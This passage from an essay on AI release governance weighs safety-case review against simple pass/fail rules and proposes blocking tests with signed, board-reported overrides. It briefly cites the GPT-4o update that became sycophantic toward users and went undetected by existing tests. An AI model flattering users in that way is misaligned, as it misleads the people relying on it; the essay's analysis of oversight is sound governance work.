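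All of these documents record what a company claimed, when, and the reasons it gave. Reviewers can look for gaps in the argument, and after an incident they can find the assumption that failed. But they can't confirm the evidence unless they can see the raw results or repeat the tests, so a regulator who receives only the document has to trust the company about much of it.

Buhl and colleagues note that the reviewer of a safety case sometimes also makes the decision, as when a regulator does both. This gives the review real power. But if the company's own leaders do both, the people who want to release the product are also judging the argument for releasing it.

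### The case for simple pass/fail rules

Someone could object that relying so much on judgement gives companies too many ways to excuse a release. A rule such as "no release if the model complies with more than 20% of dangerous requests" is much easier to enforce. An outsider needs only the score and the method to check whether the company followed it, and executives can't reinterpret it just before a launch. The GPT-4o case partly supports this objection, because OpenAI was free to weigh all the evidence and gave too much weight to users' approval.

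But a rule based on OpenAI's existing tests would have approved the update too, since none of them measured sycophancy. The only warning came from experts who felt that something was wrong, and a simple rule doesn't account for such judgments. A developer can follow every rule and still build something dangerous in a way that no rule covers. Older industries had a similar problem. Buhl and colleagues explain that assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to mean following specific design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics argued that these rules did not encourage developers to assess the safety of the whole system, and safety cases developed as an alternative.

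Companies can combine the two approaches by letting a failed test block a release and treating a pass only as permission to go on to the wider review. This keeps the part of the rule that is easiest to enforce, without requiring anyone to accept a pass as proof of safety.

Every blocking test will also stop some good models. With ten tests like those in the 1,000-release example, only about a third of good models would pass them all. Staff who see that many false alarms will start asking for exceptions. A company is therefore better off keeping only a few blocking tests, for the most serious harms, and requiring anyone who overrides one to sign a written reason before the release and send it to the board and the outside evaluators.
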